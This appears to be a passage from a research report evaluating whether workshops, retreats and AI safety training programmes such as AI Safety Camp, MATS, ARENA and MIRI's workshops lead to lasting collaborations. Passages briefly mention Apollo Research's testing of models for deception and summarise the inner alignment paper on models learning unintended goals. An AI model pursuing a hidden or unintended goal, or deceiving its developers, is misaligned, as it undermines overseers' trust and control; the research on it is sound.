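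Chance is also a less convincing explanation for this gain than it might be in a smaller study. The winners had received their doctorates about a year earlier than the losers on average, a slight difference that Ginther and Na attribute to a change after 2014 that gave previous applicants another opportunity to attend. They adjusted for years since the doctorate. Among the 365 women in the earlier tenure study, the estimated gain was slightly larger, at 3.5 coauthors.

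The Innovation Labs spent five days forming teams, but participants later gained coauthors no faster than the control group. CeMENT spent two days on advice and feedback without asking anyone to start a joint project, and its participants gained coauthors elsewhere. The two trials are not directly comparable, because CeMENT involved about five times as many people and had a much longer follow-up. Still, they give organisers reason to doubt that putting people into teams is the best way for a short event to help them collaborate.

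### Short courses without a comparison group

Evidence of this quality is lacking for the summer schools and technical courses considered here. Two of the more informative follow-ups, one of bioinformatics courses and one of a cancer research workshop, include only people who attended.

Brazas and Ouellette (2016), in *Continuing Education Workshops in Bioinformatics Positively Impact Research and Careers*, surveyed former participants in Canadian courses on analysing biological data. The courses lasted one to two weeks at first and two to five days from 2008, and had trained more than 2,000 people by the time of the survey. The organisers had email addresses for 1,276 of them, and 256 returned usable answers.

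Of those 256 people, 174 (68 percent) had met new contacts at a course, and most of this group still corresponded with them at least occasionally. Nearly half said the courses had contributed to at least one publication. Forty-six people (18 percent) reported an effect on their career, such as a new job or a promotion, and some of them may also have reported a publication.

These percentages can't be generalised to everyone who took a course. If nobody missing from the survey benefited, the 46 people would be only about 2 percent of all participants. Satisfied participants were probably more likely to reply, especially since the organisers encouraged responses by appealing to people's sense of community and mentioning that the courses' funding was at risk. Brazas and Ouellette also acknowledge that people who pay for a course may be unusually motivated. Some would presumably have learned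 the same methods from a colleague or a textbook.

The survey is more useful for showing what kind of benefit people remember. Respondents could say which skills they still used and whether these had contributed to a paper. But a paper that used skills from a course was not necessarily written with somebody from the course, and the researchers did not report how many contacts became coauthors.

The cancer research workshop is closer in form to a residential alignment workshop. *Evaluation of an intensive workshop on research methods in supportive oncology* (Bryant, Krok-Schoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-day event where early-career researchers learn to design studies on the care and quality of life of people with cancer. All 286 people who attended between 2015 and 2022 finished a full research plan or grant proposal during the week. One participant felt the week was more productive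 than a month of working at home.

The workshop produced finished proposals, but each participant had to submit an outline of the study with their application, so most already had a project. The evaluation does not show how many would have finished a proposal without the workshop, and Bryant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no long-term data on grants or collaborations.

Participants gave the workshop almost the highest possible ratings every year, and the ratings hardly changed when it moved online in 2021. Such ratings are a poor guide to lasting effects. CeMENT participants also rated their workshop highly, at 6.6 out of 7 on average, and it seems to have changed their careers. Most people at the Innovation Labs were enthusiastic too, but the labs had much less effect later.

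A better comparison would have been between attendees and rejected applicants. The oncology workshop accepted 56 percent of applicants on average, so its organisers must have turned away more than 200 people over the eight years, each of whom had supplied a research record and an outline. Looking up the later grants and papers of both groups would have shown whether attendees did better at all, although a selection effect would have remained because the organisers had presumably chosen the stronger applicants. Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected would have come closer to the effect of the workshop.

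### Careers without collaborations, and collaborations without careers

CeMENT shows how a workshop can improve someone's career without creating a lasting collaboration. A mentor can explain in ten minutes what a tenure committee expects, and a comment on a draft can save months of work. Participants keep benefiting after the advice ends because they have a better paper or know which job to apply for. A lasting collaboration requires more, because two people have to want the same project, be free to work on it at the same time, and keep choosing to work with each other rather than with other people.

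Someone at an alignment workshop might learn that a research group is hiring, get the job, and spend five years working with colleagues who did not attend. The workshop would have changed that person's career and possibly added a researcher to the field, but a search for joint papers between participants would find nothing. So career changes after AI Safety Camp are not evidence that its teams stayed together.

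A meeting can also change who works together without changing participants' output or careers. After the political science meeting was cancelled, fewer of its intended participants wrote papers with one another, but their total output did not fall. Similarly, two established researchers who meet at a workshop may write together for years without any effect on their jobs, because each would otherwise have found another coauthor. Their collaboration could still produce better research than the collaborations it replaced.

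Joint work can even count for less than work done alone. Ginther and Na cite research by the economist Heather Sarsons, who found that women in economics received less credit for coauthored papers than men did. A woman in the field could therefore gain a productive long-term collaborator and still have a weaker case for promotion than if she had published the same number of papers alone.

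## What have AI Safety Camp and the longer alignment training programmes produced?

AI Safety Camp puts strangers into research teams, so its alumni are a good group to study for lasting collaborations in alignment. In the current format, a research lead proposes a project, chooses the rest of the team and guides the work. The earliest editions were residential, but the camp had moved online by its fourth. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's event listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, describes an edition with 27 projects that ran from January to April 2026. Participants committed to ten hours a week and joined weekly meetings.

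The online camp gives teammates three months to find out whether they work well together, compared with about a week at a residential workshop. But the camp's teams meet only on calls, and many members fit the project around a job or a degree.

Holton and Yagudin wrote the most detailed evaluation of the camp in January 2024 for Arb Research, a consultancy. They surveyed people from every edition and received 24 answers, from about 10 percent of all participants. Since people with strong opinions are more likely to answer, they also looked up the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Nothing as detailed seems to have appeared since, although one of the camp's organisers said at the time that Arb was working on a second report.

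### From 21 people to eight

Holton and Yagudin wanted to know how many people would not have entered the field without the camp. They looked for participants who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or any work that grew out of it. Of the 101 people, 21 met this description.

Many of the 21 would probably have published anyway, because a student interested enough to join a research camp is often a year or two away from a first paper. Holton and Yagudin therefore removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. This left eight people who had plausibly changed course after the camp. From that figure, they estimated with 70 percent confidence that 5 to 10 percent of future participants would do the same.

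The survey produced two further estimates, one higher and one lower:

| Who counts as a new researcher | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked participants with a first publication after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, without earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, if the camp was pivotal for nobody who didn't respond | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

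A range of 5 to 10 percent is narrower than the data justify. Even if Holton and Yagudin judged all eight cases correctly, eight people out of 101 is compatible with an underlying rate of about 4 to 15 percent.

Holton and Yagudin may also have misjudged some cases, because they had no control group. They excluded 13 people with research experience, who looked most likely to enter the field anyway, but that doesn't show what the other eight would have done without the camp. Someone with no research background who signs up for months of alignment work is already unusually interested, and Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp attracts such people. They could also have excluded too many people, since an experienced AI researcher who turned to safety because of the camp would be among the 13.

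The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment for $10,000. Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp, and the assessment presents Leech as typical of the researchers the camp produces. The directors and the organisers had a chance to comment before publication. Holton, who investigated independently, had expected to find that virtually everyone was already heading into the field and was surprised by how many were not. The ties to the camp matter more because the result depends on judgements about a few people's careers rather than on a simple count.

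### What became of the teams

Holton and Yagudin's estimate of 5 to 10 percent measures career changes and excludes most of what a lasting team would produce. If four teammates had spent three years publishing papers that grew out of their camp project, none of those papers would have counted.

The median survey respondent had interacted with five other people from the camp since it ended, and several had interacted with 10 to 15. The first eight editions divided about 250 people among 74 teams, so a typical participant had two or three teammates, and the five contacts probably included people from other teams. But a single email could count as an interaction. The median respondent also felt comfortable reaching out to five people, which is useful when looking for a job or advice but is not a collaboration.

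Two of the 24 respondents mentioned new AI safety collaborations with people they had met through the camp, on subjects unrelated to their camp projects. These collaborations are better evidence than the original teams, because nobody had arranged for these people to keep working together. The two respondents make up 8 percent of the sample, or less than 1 percent of all participants if no other participant formed such a collaboration. The true share could well be higher, since respondents seem to have brought these collaborations up themselves. Holton and Yagudin don't report how long the collaborations lasted or whether they led to papers.

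Other participants continued their camp projects, which attracted about $600,000 in outside grants. The median initial funding was $20,000, and some projects received more than $100,000. A grant is a good sign that a project outlived the camp, but the total doesn't show how many teams won money or how many of the original members stayed. As with the hackathon projects at Microsoft, the work may continue after the team has broken up.

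Holton and Yagudin did not check which teammates published together again, although they had already looked through the publication histories of 101 people. Hawk and colleagues could have made the same check for the Innovation Labs, but also did not.

The camp's organisers also list organisations that alumni helped to found. By early 2024, five of these had at least two alumni among their founders: Apollo Research, Arb Research, AI Safety Support, AI Standards Lab and the research group ACS. These co-founders may have met at the camp, but they may also have attended different editions or already known each other.

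The five cases differ in strength. AI Standards Lab is the clearest, because it grew directly out of work done at the camp. One of the camp's founders also started AI Safety Support, so participation in the camp may have contributed little to its founding. The evaluators also counted their own company, Arb, among the results. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker listing now gives totals of ten organisations and 43 jobs, but such totals can only grow and don't show what share of participants benefited.

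### What the online editions leave open

All three editions that Holton and Yagudin tracked took place online. They chose these editions because participants had had time to publish, and because a consistent format would reduce differences caused by location and organisation. The choice suited their purpose, but the tracking data cannot show what living together adds.

The survey included people from the residential editions, but Holton and Yagudin do not report those participants' answers separately, and 24 responses would have been too few for a useful comparison.

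An alumnus who commented on Holton and Yagudin's assessment thought the camp's main benefit was social encouragement to take up the work, and guessed that this would be 20 times stronger in person. The same person estimated that only about a quarter of their cohort needed such encouragement. They also recalled that the camp accepted about 80 percent of applicants in 2018, when the field was so small that only very committed people applied. Even with better records, comparing residential and online alumni would therefore mix the effect of living together with the effect of a change in who attended.

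In the Scialog comparison, participants at online meetings formed teams almost as readily as those who met in person, but got to know far fewer people. This indirectly suggests that a residential AI Safety Camp might produce about as many continuing project teams as an online one while leaving participants with more than five later contacts. Some of those contacts could become collaborators years later.

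### MATS

MATS is a research fellowship that places people with mentors from AI companies, safety organisations and universities. It advertised a 12-week programme for summer 2026, then shortened the programme to 10 weeks for autumn 2026, when it began running three a year. Most fellows work in Berkeley or London, and MATS pays for their housing and meals.

MATS reported in 2026 that, of its alumni who finished before 2025, 80 percent work directly in AI safety or security and 10 percent have co-founded an AI safety start-up that is still active. More than 500 people have taken part in the programme, and they have coauthored over 200 papers.

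MATS is also very selective. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, a 2026 analysis prepared to help redesign the selection process, reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. Many of those 120 would presumably have found work in the field without MATS, and the published outcomes include no comparison with rejected applicants.

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, largely accepts this. In a comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, he argued that much of the programme's benefit comes from speeding up people who might have entered AI safety anyway, not from converting people who would have done something else. If so, the 80 percent is a poor measure of the effect, and months or years saved would be a better one. The same applies to collaborators, since two fellows who meet at MATS might otherwise have met at a later job.

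The 80 percent figure for MATS is hard to interpret, as a comparison with a less intensive programme shows. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* follows 342 people who took an introductory course. About 5 percent were working on AI safety when they were accepted, and 37 percent were doing so roughly full-time by early 2024. MATS's higher figure could come from better training, stronger applicants, or both.

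In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes about the connections they had made, and 72 people, or 46 percent, responded. MATS reports that 63 percent of respondents had met a research collaborator through the programme and 54 percent had met a mentor or adviser. Fifteen percent had made none of the kinds of connections the survey asked about.

The response rate leaves a lot of room for error. The first four programmes had about 157 alumni, and the 63 percent of respondents who had met a collaborator amount to about 45 people. The true share could be anywhere from 29 percent, if none of the non-respondents had met one, to 83 percent, if all of them had.

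Even the lowest of these figures is well above the 15.6 percent of political scientists who later wrote with someone from their conference. But the political science figure counts only people who wrote something together, whereas MATS alumni decided for themselves who was a collaborator. A collaborator could also be a mentor's colleague or someone they met at a Bay Area networking event, and MATS does not report how many of these pairs finished a project or started a second one. Forty-six percent of respondents said they would benefit from more connections to research collaborators, so many had not found all the partners they needed.

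Publication figures don't fill the gap, because neither survey of MATS alumni reports who wrote with whom. In the survey cited above, 68 percent of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, a web forum. A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, perhaps three in ten of all alumni at the time. *Where do MATS alumni go?* breaks down the results for 106 of them by cohort. At least 70 percent of those from the oldest cohorts it lists had published since MATS, compared with 33 percent from the newest. Most of that difference is probably because the older cohorts had had more time to publish.

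The employment data in that analysis may also be unreliable. In the newest cohort, 94 percent of respondents reportedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100 percent at a frontier lab (a company that develops the most advanced AI models). Unless almost everyone had two employers, either the categories overlap or the coding is wrong.

MATS could help collaborations last through its extension phase, in which many fellows continue their research after the main programme with further funding and support. Kidd wrote in early 2024 that 63 percent of past participants had applied for funding to continue for at least four months and that 85 percent of those had received it, which is more than half of all past participants. Hawk and colleagues recommended this kind of support for teams from the Innovation Labs.

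A later extension phase included 36 people in London, Berkeley and elsewhere. MATS reports that 75 percent of them published a paper, forum post or codebase, and that 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Only 6 percent were at technical safety organisations, while a third were doing independent research. Independent researchers depend more on finding their own collaborators, so the lack of data on their partnerships is especially unfortunate.

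### Apollo Research and shared credit

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is probably the best-known organisation that both AI Safety Camp and MATS count among their successes. Two of its founders attended the camp, as did at least four people who later worked there. Respondents to Holton and Yagudin's survey named it among their later projects with people from the camp.

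Marius Hobbhahn attended MATS in early 2023 and co-founded Apollo Research after concluding that nobody was building tests for deception, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Asya, who wrote it, is a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS. Hobbhahn has run Apollo ever since. An alumnus wrote in MATS's survey that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS".

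Apollo has existed long enough to count as a lasting collaboration if its founders are still working together. It is less clear which programme deserves the credit. The camp may have introduced people to one another and to the field, and MATS may have supplied the idea and the time to develop it. Both could have been necessary, in which case each programme can truthfully claim that Apollo would not exist without it. But adding the two programmes' results together would count Apollo twice. Leap Labs, another AI safety company, also appears on both lists.

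Many people attend more than one of these programmes. One person who commented on Holton and Yagudin's assessment had started in alignment at AI Safety Camp, joined an online research community through the camp's mentors, taken an introductory course, attended MATS twice and then won funding for independent research. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had moved in the other direction and was working on a project at AI Safety Camp. If two such people start an organisation together, asking where they first met is not enough to tell which programme was responsible.

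The figure for start-ups may also become harder to interpret. In autumn 2026 MATS introduced a track for founders and people who want to build up the field, so some future participants will arrive with plans to start an organisation. A rise in the number of founders would then partly reflect whom MATS had chosen.

### ARENA and ML4Good

ARENA is a five-week technical course at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office shared by safety researchers and several training programmes. The course teaches the machine learning skills needed for alignment research, and participants spend much of their time programming in pairs. ARENA reports that its eighth edition, held in May and June 2026, received 571 applications, and that 26 of the 27 people who started the course finished it.

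All 26 participants answered a survey on the last day of the course, which was too early to show whether any collaboration would last. Six had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, all secured before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process, two of them because they were at ARENA or LISA. ARENA describes these two as counterfactual placements, although neither had yet been hired.

When asked an open question about the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 of the 26 participants mentioned skills or knowledge and 12 mentioned personal connections in the field. Much of their praise was for lunches and dinners at LISA, where they met people from outside the course. They lived together in a building 40 minutes away, and several thought that living nearer would have made the group closer.

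These comments suggest a trade-off for organisers of residential workshops. Participants at a house in the countryside spend more time with one another but don't meet people from other organisations over lunch. An office like LISA may therefore be better for finding an employer or mentor, and a remote house for getting to know a possible teammate.

ARENA also has unusual data on pairs, because participants rate their programming sessions every day and an algorithm uses the ratings to match them with people they work well with. The matching is probably good for learning, but it would make the records harder to use for research. Partners who often worked together would be those who already got on, and their later joint projects might have happened without the pairing.

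ML4Good is the only one of these programmes that currently meets the definition of a residential workshop, but less is known about its results than about those of the others. A camp in Germany lasted ten days, according to Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp 2024*. ML4Good (2026) advertises eight-day camps for about 20 people, with a technical track and a governance and strategy track.

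Carolina Oliveira, a former staff member, described the selection process in an interview with Gaspar. Each camp receives about 130 to 150 applications. Staff interview around 40 applicants for 15 minutes each, mainly about their motivation and plans, and admit about 20. Because this process selects for commitment, a fair comparison group would be hard to find.

According to Oliveira, ML4Good's founder had tried hackathons, online courses and talks before concluding that a bootcamp gave the best value for money in persuading people to work full-time on AI safety, but Oliveira gave no figures. Participants agree to answer surveys after the camp, but ML4Good does not appear to have published the results. Follow-up consists mostly of updates and occasional meetups at conferences. ML4Good names organisations where alumni now work or train, including the UK's AI safety institute, the European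 Commission and MATS, but doesn't say how many went to each.

ML4Good planned 12 camps in the year of the interview. With 20 people at each, that would make 2,280 pairs of participants who had spent a week in the same house. Nobody seems to have checked how many such pairs later worked together, which is a missed opportunity.

| | AI Safety Camp | MATS | ARENA | ML4Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three months, part-time | 10 to 12 weeks | Five weeks | Eight days |
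| Setting | Online | Mostly Berkeley and London | Shared office in London | Residential |
| Main activity | Team project | Research with a mentor | Technical course | Introductory training |
| Survey with the most detail on contacts | 24 people, about 10% of participants | 72 people, 46% of alumni | 26 people, everyone who finished | No published results found |
| Result on collaboration | Two people reported new collaborations outside their project | 63% met a collaborator | 12 people valued their new connections | None |

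### Mentors, credentials and peers

A programme can help its alumni by giving them a good mentor, a credential that employers recognise, or peers to work with. Of these, a short workshop without senior researchers or a selective reputation could easily offer only peers. The survey results differ on which of the three matters most.

In the 2024 MATS survey of 72 alumni, respondents rated their peers slightly above their mentors. Eighty-two percent called peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72 percent for mentorship, a difference of about seven people. Mentoring varied in quality and was less useful when mentors had little time or experience.

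When asked about the programme's effect on outcomes, alumni cited skills and credentials more often than connections. Of the 123 respondents to the 2025 survey, 32 credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. *Where do MATS alumni go?* concludes that connections and résumés dominate this list, although more alumni chose skills than either. The ranking is uncertain because only about a quarter of respondents chose even the most popular answer.

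The categories also overlap. A mentor's reference is both a credential and a result of mentoring, and a person may have learned a skill from a peer. At ARENA, where 18 people valued skills and 12 valued connections, participants learned many of those skills by programming together.

AI Safety Camp seems to provide a credential too, though perhaps a weaker one. Fourteen of 20 respondents to Holton and Yagudin's survey had mentioned the camp in later applications, and two of them considered their work there crucial to getting grants and safety-related jobs. The same number reported new collaborations outside their camp project.

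In 2023, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, asked 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Asya reports that only six people named MATS, whereas 82 named a university group and 66 named 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. MATS was young and small at the time, and many respondents had probably chosen their careers before it existed, so the low count doesn't show that it has little effect on the people who attend. The survey suggests that many people became interested in the field through a local group or their own reading, well before they applied to a training programme.

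Peers may be valuable without becoming coauthors. Alumni in the 2024 MATS survey described peers who commented on drafts, discussed plans, told them about opportunities or made independent research less lonely. The women who attended CeMENT's two-day mentoring workshop reported similar support, but almost none of their additional coauthors came from the workshop.

The clearest examples of collaborations continuing after MATS are between fellows and their mentors. One survey respondent had been in regular research discussions with their mentor for almost two years. Asya describes a student who met a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, at a university group's retreat, did MATS at Redwood, and has worked there ever since. These are success stories and may not be typical, but the pattern is plausible because a mentor often has an established research agenda and sometimes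 a job to offer, while two fellows who enjoy working together may be hired by different organisations when the programme ends.

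## What collaborations have come out of alignment research workshops and retreats?

At a research workshop, participants spend a few days on open problems and then go home, usually without a mentor, grant or job to keep them working together. The most complete public record of such events in alignment comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI published participant lists, results and fairly candid reviews, so readers can trace what some participants did next. At least two theoretical papers came out of its events. Two people who had worked on one of these papers published together again more than two years after the workshop, but by then MIRI had hired one of them.

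### Five workshops in a year

MIRI did mostly public outreach until early 2013, when it turned to research. Its director writes in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that a week-long experiment with four researchers in November 2012 had suggested the workshop format.

| Workshop | Length | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | One week | 4 | Core of a paper on truth in probabilistic logic |
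| April 2013 | Three weeks | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | Paper on robust cooperation, progress on two other problems |
| July 2013 | One week | 8 | One result, described in a blog post |
| September 2013 | One week | 11 | New problems in decision theory |
| November 2013 | One week | 11 | Partial results, developed further in December |
| December 2013 | One week | 13 | Seven technical reports |

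The 2013 workshops had 35 different participants. Of these, 23 had applied to attend, and about half of those 23 had little or no previous contact with MIRI. First-time attendees were happy to have come, with a median rating of 8.5 out of 10.

MIRI wanted its workshops to find people to hire, make progress on its research problems, and interest more researchers in them. Its director thought the workshops had achieved the first two aims. They had also introduced many people to the research, but this led to less independent work than the director had hoped. Almost all the participants were under 30 and had published little. By the following summer, MIRI had concluded that newcomers could rarely contribute much at a workshop without better tutorials and more time to think (*Our mid-2014 strategic plan*, 2014). It decided to fill its research workshops mostly with "veterans" who had followed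 the work for years.

This admission is useful because the organiser had every reason to be positive. A week was enough to interest strangers in a difficult theoretical subject, but it rarely made them productive partners.

The December reports also show how author lists can miss joint work. At least four of the seven reports have a single author. But according to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), several of the seven build on results from the July and November workshops and on research that Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein and others did between the two workshops.

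### The robust cooperation paper

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies computer programs that play this game once after reading each other's source code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It isn't obvious what two FairBots would do, because each one's choice depends on the other's.

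Two copies of FairBot cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. FairBot's design guarantees that a proof of mutual cooperation would make both copies cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists. Vladimir Slepnev had already shown this in an unpublished draft. The six authors added a general theory of such programs and a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but takes advantage of opponents that cooperate with everyone.

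Barasz and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that they developed the project at the April 2013 workshop. MIRI's *Research Workshops* page adds that participants were improving on earlier work by Patrick LaVictoire, one of the six co-authors. The workshop therefore seems to have brought the team together around an existing problem.

At least one of the 15 pairs among the six authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, had collaborated in 2009 and earlier. The subject also had an active community on a decision theory mailing list, which MIRI says grew out of a workshop in March 2010 and was still producing results at the end of 2013, mostly from people MIRI did not employ. Slepnev was among the main contributors. Without the April workshop, some version of the paper might still have emerged from that group, perhaps later and with different authors.

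The mailing list is one of the longest-lasting results of any of these events. It kept some of the people from the 2010 workshop in contact, and people who hadn't attended could also contribute. But it is hard to know how many contributors first met at the workshop.

Among the six authors, Fallenstein and Christiano clearly published together again more than two years after the April workshop. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) lists a paper on the foundations of game theory that they wrote with Jessica Taylor and posted in August 2015, 28 months later. MIRI classes it as based on work from before 2015, so the two may have done much of the research within the first two years. Searching the other pairs' publications could turn up more cases.

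Fallenstein and Christiano had other ties besides the April workshop. They met again at MIRI's workshops in December 2013 and May 2014, and both did research between the events. Christiano was a MIRI research associate. Fallenstein became a full-time researcher there in April 2014, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), and LaVictoire followed in March 2015. Yudkowsky already worked there, so MIRI now employed half the team.

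All six authors attended the nine-day workshop in May 2014. Five of them attended at least one MIRI workshop between August and December 2016, though no workshop included all five. These five had clearly stayed in touch with MIRI, but their attendance doesn't show that they were still doing research together.

Other people also took up the idea. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites a 2019 paper by Andrew Critch on a version of the result for programs with limited computing power, and a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. All three had taken part in MIRI events, but they had also all been at the University of California, Berkeley, which is a simpler explanation for their collaboration.

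Participant lists can mislead anyone tracing such histories. MIRI's list for April 2013 is identical to its list for July 2013 and omits three of the paper's six authors, so an evaluator who relied on it would conclude that half the team had never attended. The list has only eight names, whereas Muehlhauser (2013), in *Greetings from The Executive Director*, counted Yudkowsky and 11 visitors, so someone seems to have copied the wrong list.

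### From participant to colleague

Nate Soares, MIRI's other recruit in April 2014, and Fallenstein had both attended the December 2013 workshop. They wrote at least two papers together in 2015, one with Taylor. MIRI credits its workshops with helping it recruit Soares and Fallenstein, so the event may have caused their collaboration indirectly by helping them both get jobs at MIRI.

That path was unusually direct in 2014, when MIRI described itself as the only place offering full-time jobs in its kind of research. Any two participants who got such jobs would have become colleagues. Today they could easily join different companies, institutes or universities, so hiring is as likely to separate a promising pair as to keep it together.

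In the summer of 2015, MIRI tried again with newcomers, running six three-day introductory workshops. Besides MIRI staff, 40 people attended, some of whom had been to MIRI events before. The organisers wanted to start projects and collaborations, and most of the workshops led to posts on a research forum.

At least nine of the 40 came to another MIRI workshop by the end of 2016, according to MIRI's lists. The number could be higher because MIRI named only institutions for four workshops that year. Three of the nine, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Abram Demski, had joined MIRI by the end of 2017. They were still there in 2020, working on the theory of how agents reason about a world that contains them, according to their colleague Evan Hubinger in the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*.

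Garrabrant and Eisenstat spent three days together at a workshop in May 2015 and were working for the same team five years later. But MIRI was looking for people with their interests, and they were interested enough to come, so the workshop may only have sped up an introduction that would have happened anyway.

### "Risks from Learned Optimization"

MIRI also ran a summer fellows programme with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. The programme combined training with research and lasted 16 to 18 days, slightly longer than a typical residential workshop. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), that year's 14 participants had a four-day retreat on reasoning, a two-day course on MIRI's research, three days of working on problems together, and three days of other activities, including planning future collaborations.

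More than 170 people applied for 30 places on the 2018 AI Summer Fellows Program, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before. *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* gives the dates as 27 June to 14 July. The organisers set aside all of 10 July for writing, which produced the 28 posts collected in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (2018). MIRI (2018) reported that the programme had been better than earlier ones at "seeding ongoing collaborations between participants, and between participants and MIRI staff." It gave no figures, and it was reporting only seven weeks after the programme ended.

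One of those collaborations produced a substantial paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), about what happens if training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. Developers choose the goal they train for, but the model might learn a different one that happened to give good results in training. For example, a program trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to look for red things. In a maze with blue doors, it would competently go to the wrong place. The paper calls the task of making the two goals match the "inner alignment problem".

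Hubinger told the Future of Life Institute that the project began at the summer fellows programme, where several participants became interested in the problem and decided to investigate it. The team was still writing after the programme ended, when the host of The Inside View met Hubinger's co-author Vladimir Mikulik at a conference, as the host recalled in an interview with Hubinger. The paper came out in June 2019, eleven months after the programme.

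This is good evidence for the first two stages, since a team formed at a short residential event and finished a paper. But perhaps not all five authors needed the programme to find one another. MIRI had already recruited Hubinger as a programming intern, and Garrabrant was on its staff, so these two could have met in the office. MIRI also supported the research financially, which may have helped people with other commitments spend almost a year on it.

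The paper doesn't establish the third stage. Someone would have to search all five authors' later publications to find out which of the ten possible pairs wrote together again. If Hubinger and Mikulik had a joint paper from 2022, for example, the searcher would also need to check whether they had the same employer by then.

As with the CeMENT workshop, the benefit to a participant's career can be easier to see than any lasting collaboration. For Hubinger, the paper led to work with Christiano and an internship at OpenAI, followed by a research job at MIRI. By 2024 Hubinger was leading a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment methods, according to AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024).

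MIRI used the programme partly for recruitment. The 2015 edition yielded one full-time and two part-time researchers. MIRI (2019) called the fifth edition, in August 2019, an "extended retreat". Its stated purpose was to improve participants' skills, so it could have succeeded without producing lasting teams.

### A retreat that asked again after four months

Few alignment retreats have published any follow-up. *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (Wache, 2023) describes one that did. In spring 2023, 67 people, about half of them students, spent three days together in Berlin, with most sleeping in dormitories. Participants proposed their own sessions instead of following a fixed programme, and the organisers reserved several periods for one-on-one conversations, which many participants found the most valuable part.

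At the end of the retreat, participants reported an average of 6.7 more people in the field whom they would feel comfortable asking for a small favour, such as comments on a draft. Nine participants planned to start a project as a result of it, and Wache expected that perhaps five would do so.

Four months later, 36 participants answered a follow-up survey. Twenty-six had made connections they found useful, and seven had started research collaborations with people from the retreat. More than nine had started a project of some kind, so some of the initial enthusiasm had lasted. Wache left out projects that respondents said they would have started anyway. This is more careful than most such surveys, but it relies on respondents guessing correctly what they would have done.

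The seven collaborators are 19 percent of the respondents, or 10 percent of all participants if nobody else had found a partner. The count could also be too low, because the survey asked an open question about the retreat's effects and someone who had started a collaboration might have written about something else.

The seven people could have started one collaboration as a single team, or seven if each had a different partner who did not mention it. Seven pairs would be 0.3 percent of the 2,211 possible ones. That is close to the rate of joint grant applications among researchers who shared a room at Harvard, but "started a research collaboration" could mean anything from a few calls to a finished experiment.

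Other results may have mattered more for future teams. Five people applied to MATS because of the retreat, and two of them got into its in-person programme, where they would have met new potential collaborators. Wache thought that feeling part of a European community might matter more than the concrete results, and that the survey probably measured this feeling poorly.

The survey covers the first stage and part of the second. Wache does not appear to have published a later survey, so it is unknown whether any of the collaborations lasted two years.

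### Events with no record of who worked together afterwards

ILIAD, the mathematical alignment conference, publishes papers in its own journal. ILIAD (2025) reports that the first issue contained nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference, which the organisers had planned for more than 100 people. These papers may not have come from collaborations formed at the event, since people often bring finished work to a conference. Papers for the second issue were due by 25 June 2025, two months before that year's conference, so they could not have resulted from meetings there, although some may have come from meetings the year before. Comparing author lists with attendance lists from both years would help show whether the conferences led to collaborations, but ILIAD does not seem to have published such a comparison.

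FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops bring together many established researchers, but there is little evidence of what those researchers do afterwards, and no survey of later collaborations appears to be available. *Past Events*, a page on FAR.AI's website, credits the events with "fostering a collaborative environment" that leads to new solutions. The format also varies. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes a single day with more than 40 presentations, which would have left much less time for joint work than MIRI's week-long workshops.

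These workshops could succeed without producing new teams. Researchers from competing companies might learn about one another's methods or agree on a standard without writing a paper together. On *Alignment Workshop*, the series' own page, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio praises FAR.AI's events for supporting coordinated action on safety research.

Selection would also complicate any comparison. A newcomer who attended the London workshop in March 2026 reports in *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) that the bar to attend was higher than expected. The newcomer had entered the field through a fellowship in Cambridge, and so had already met other alignment researchers. If they start a project with someone from the workshop, the fellowship may be partly responsible.

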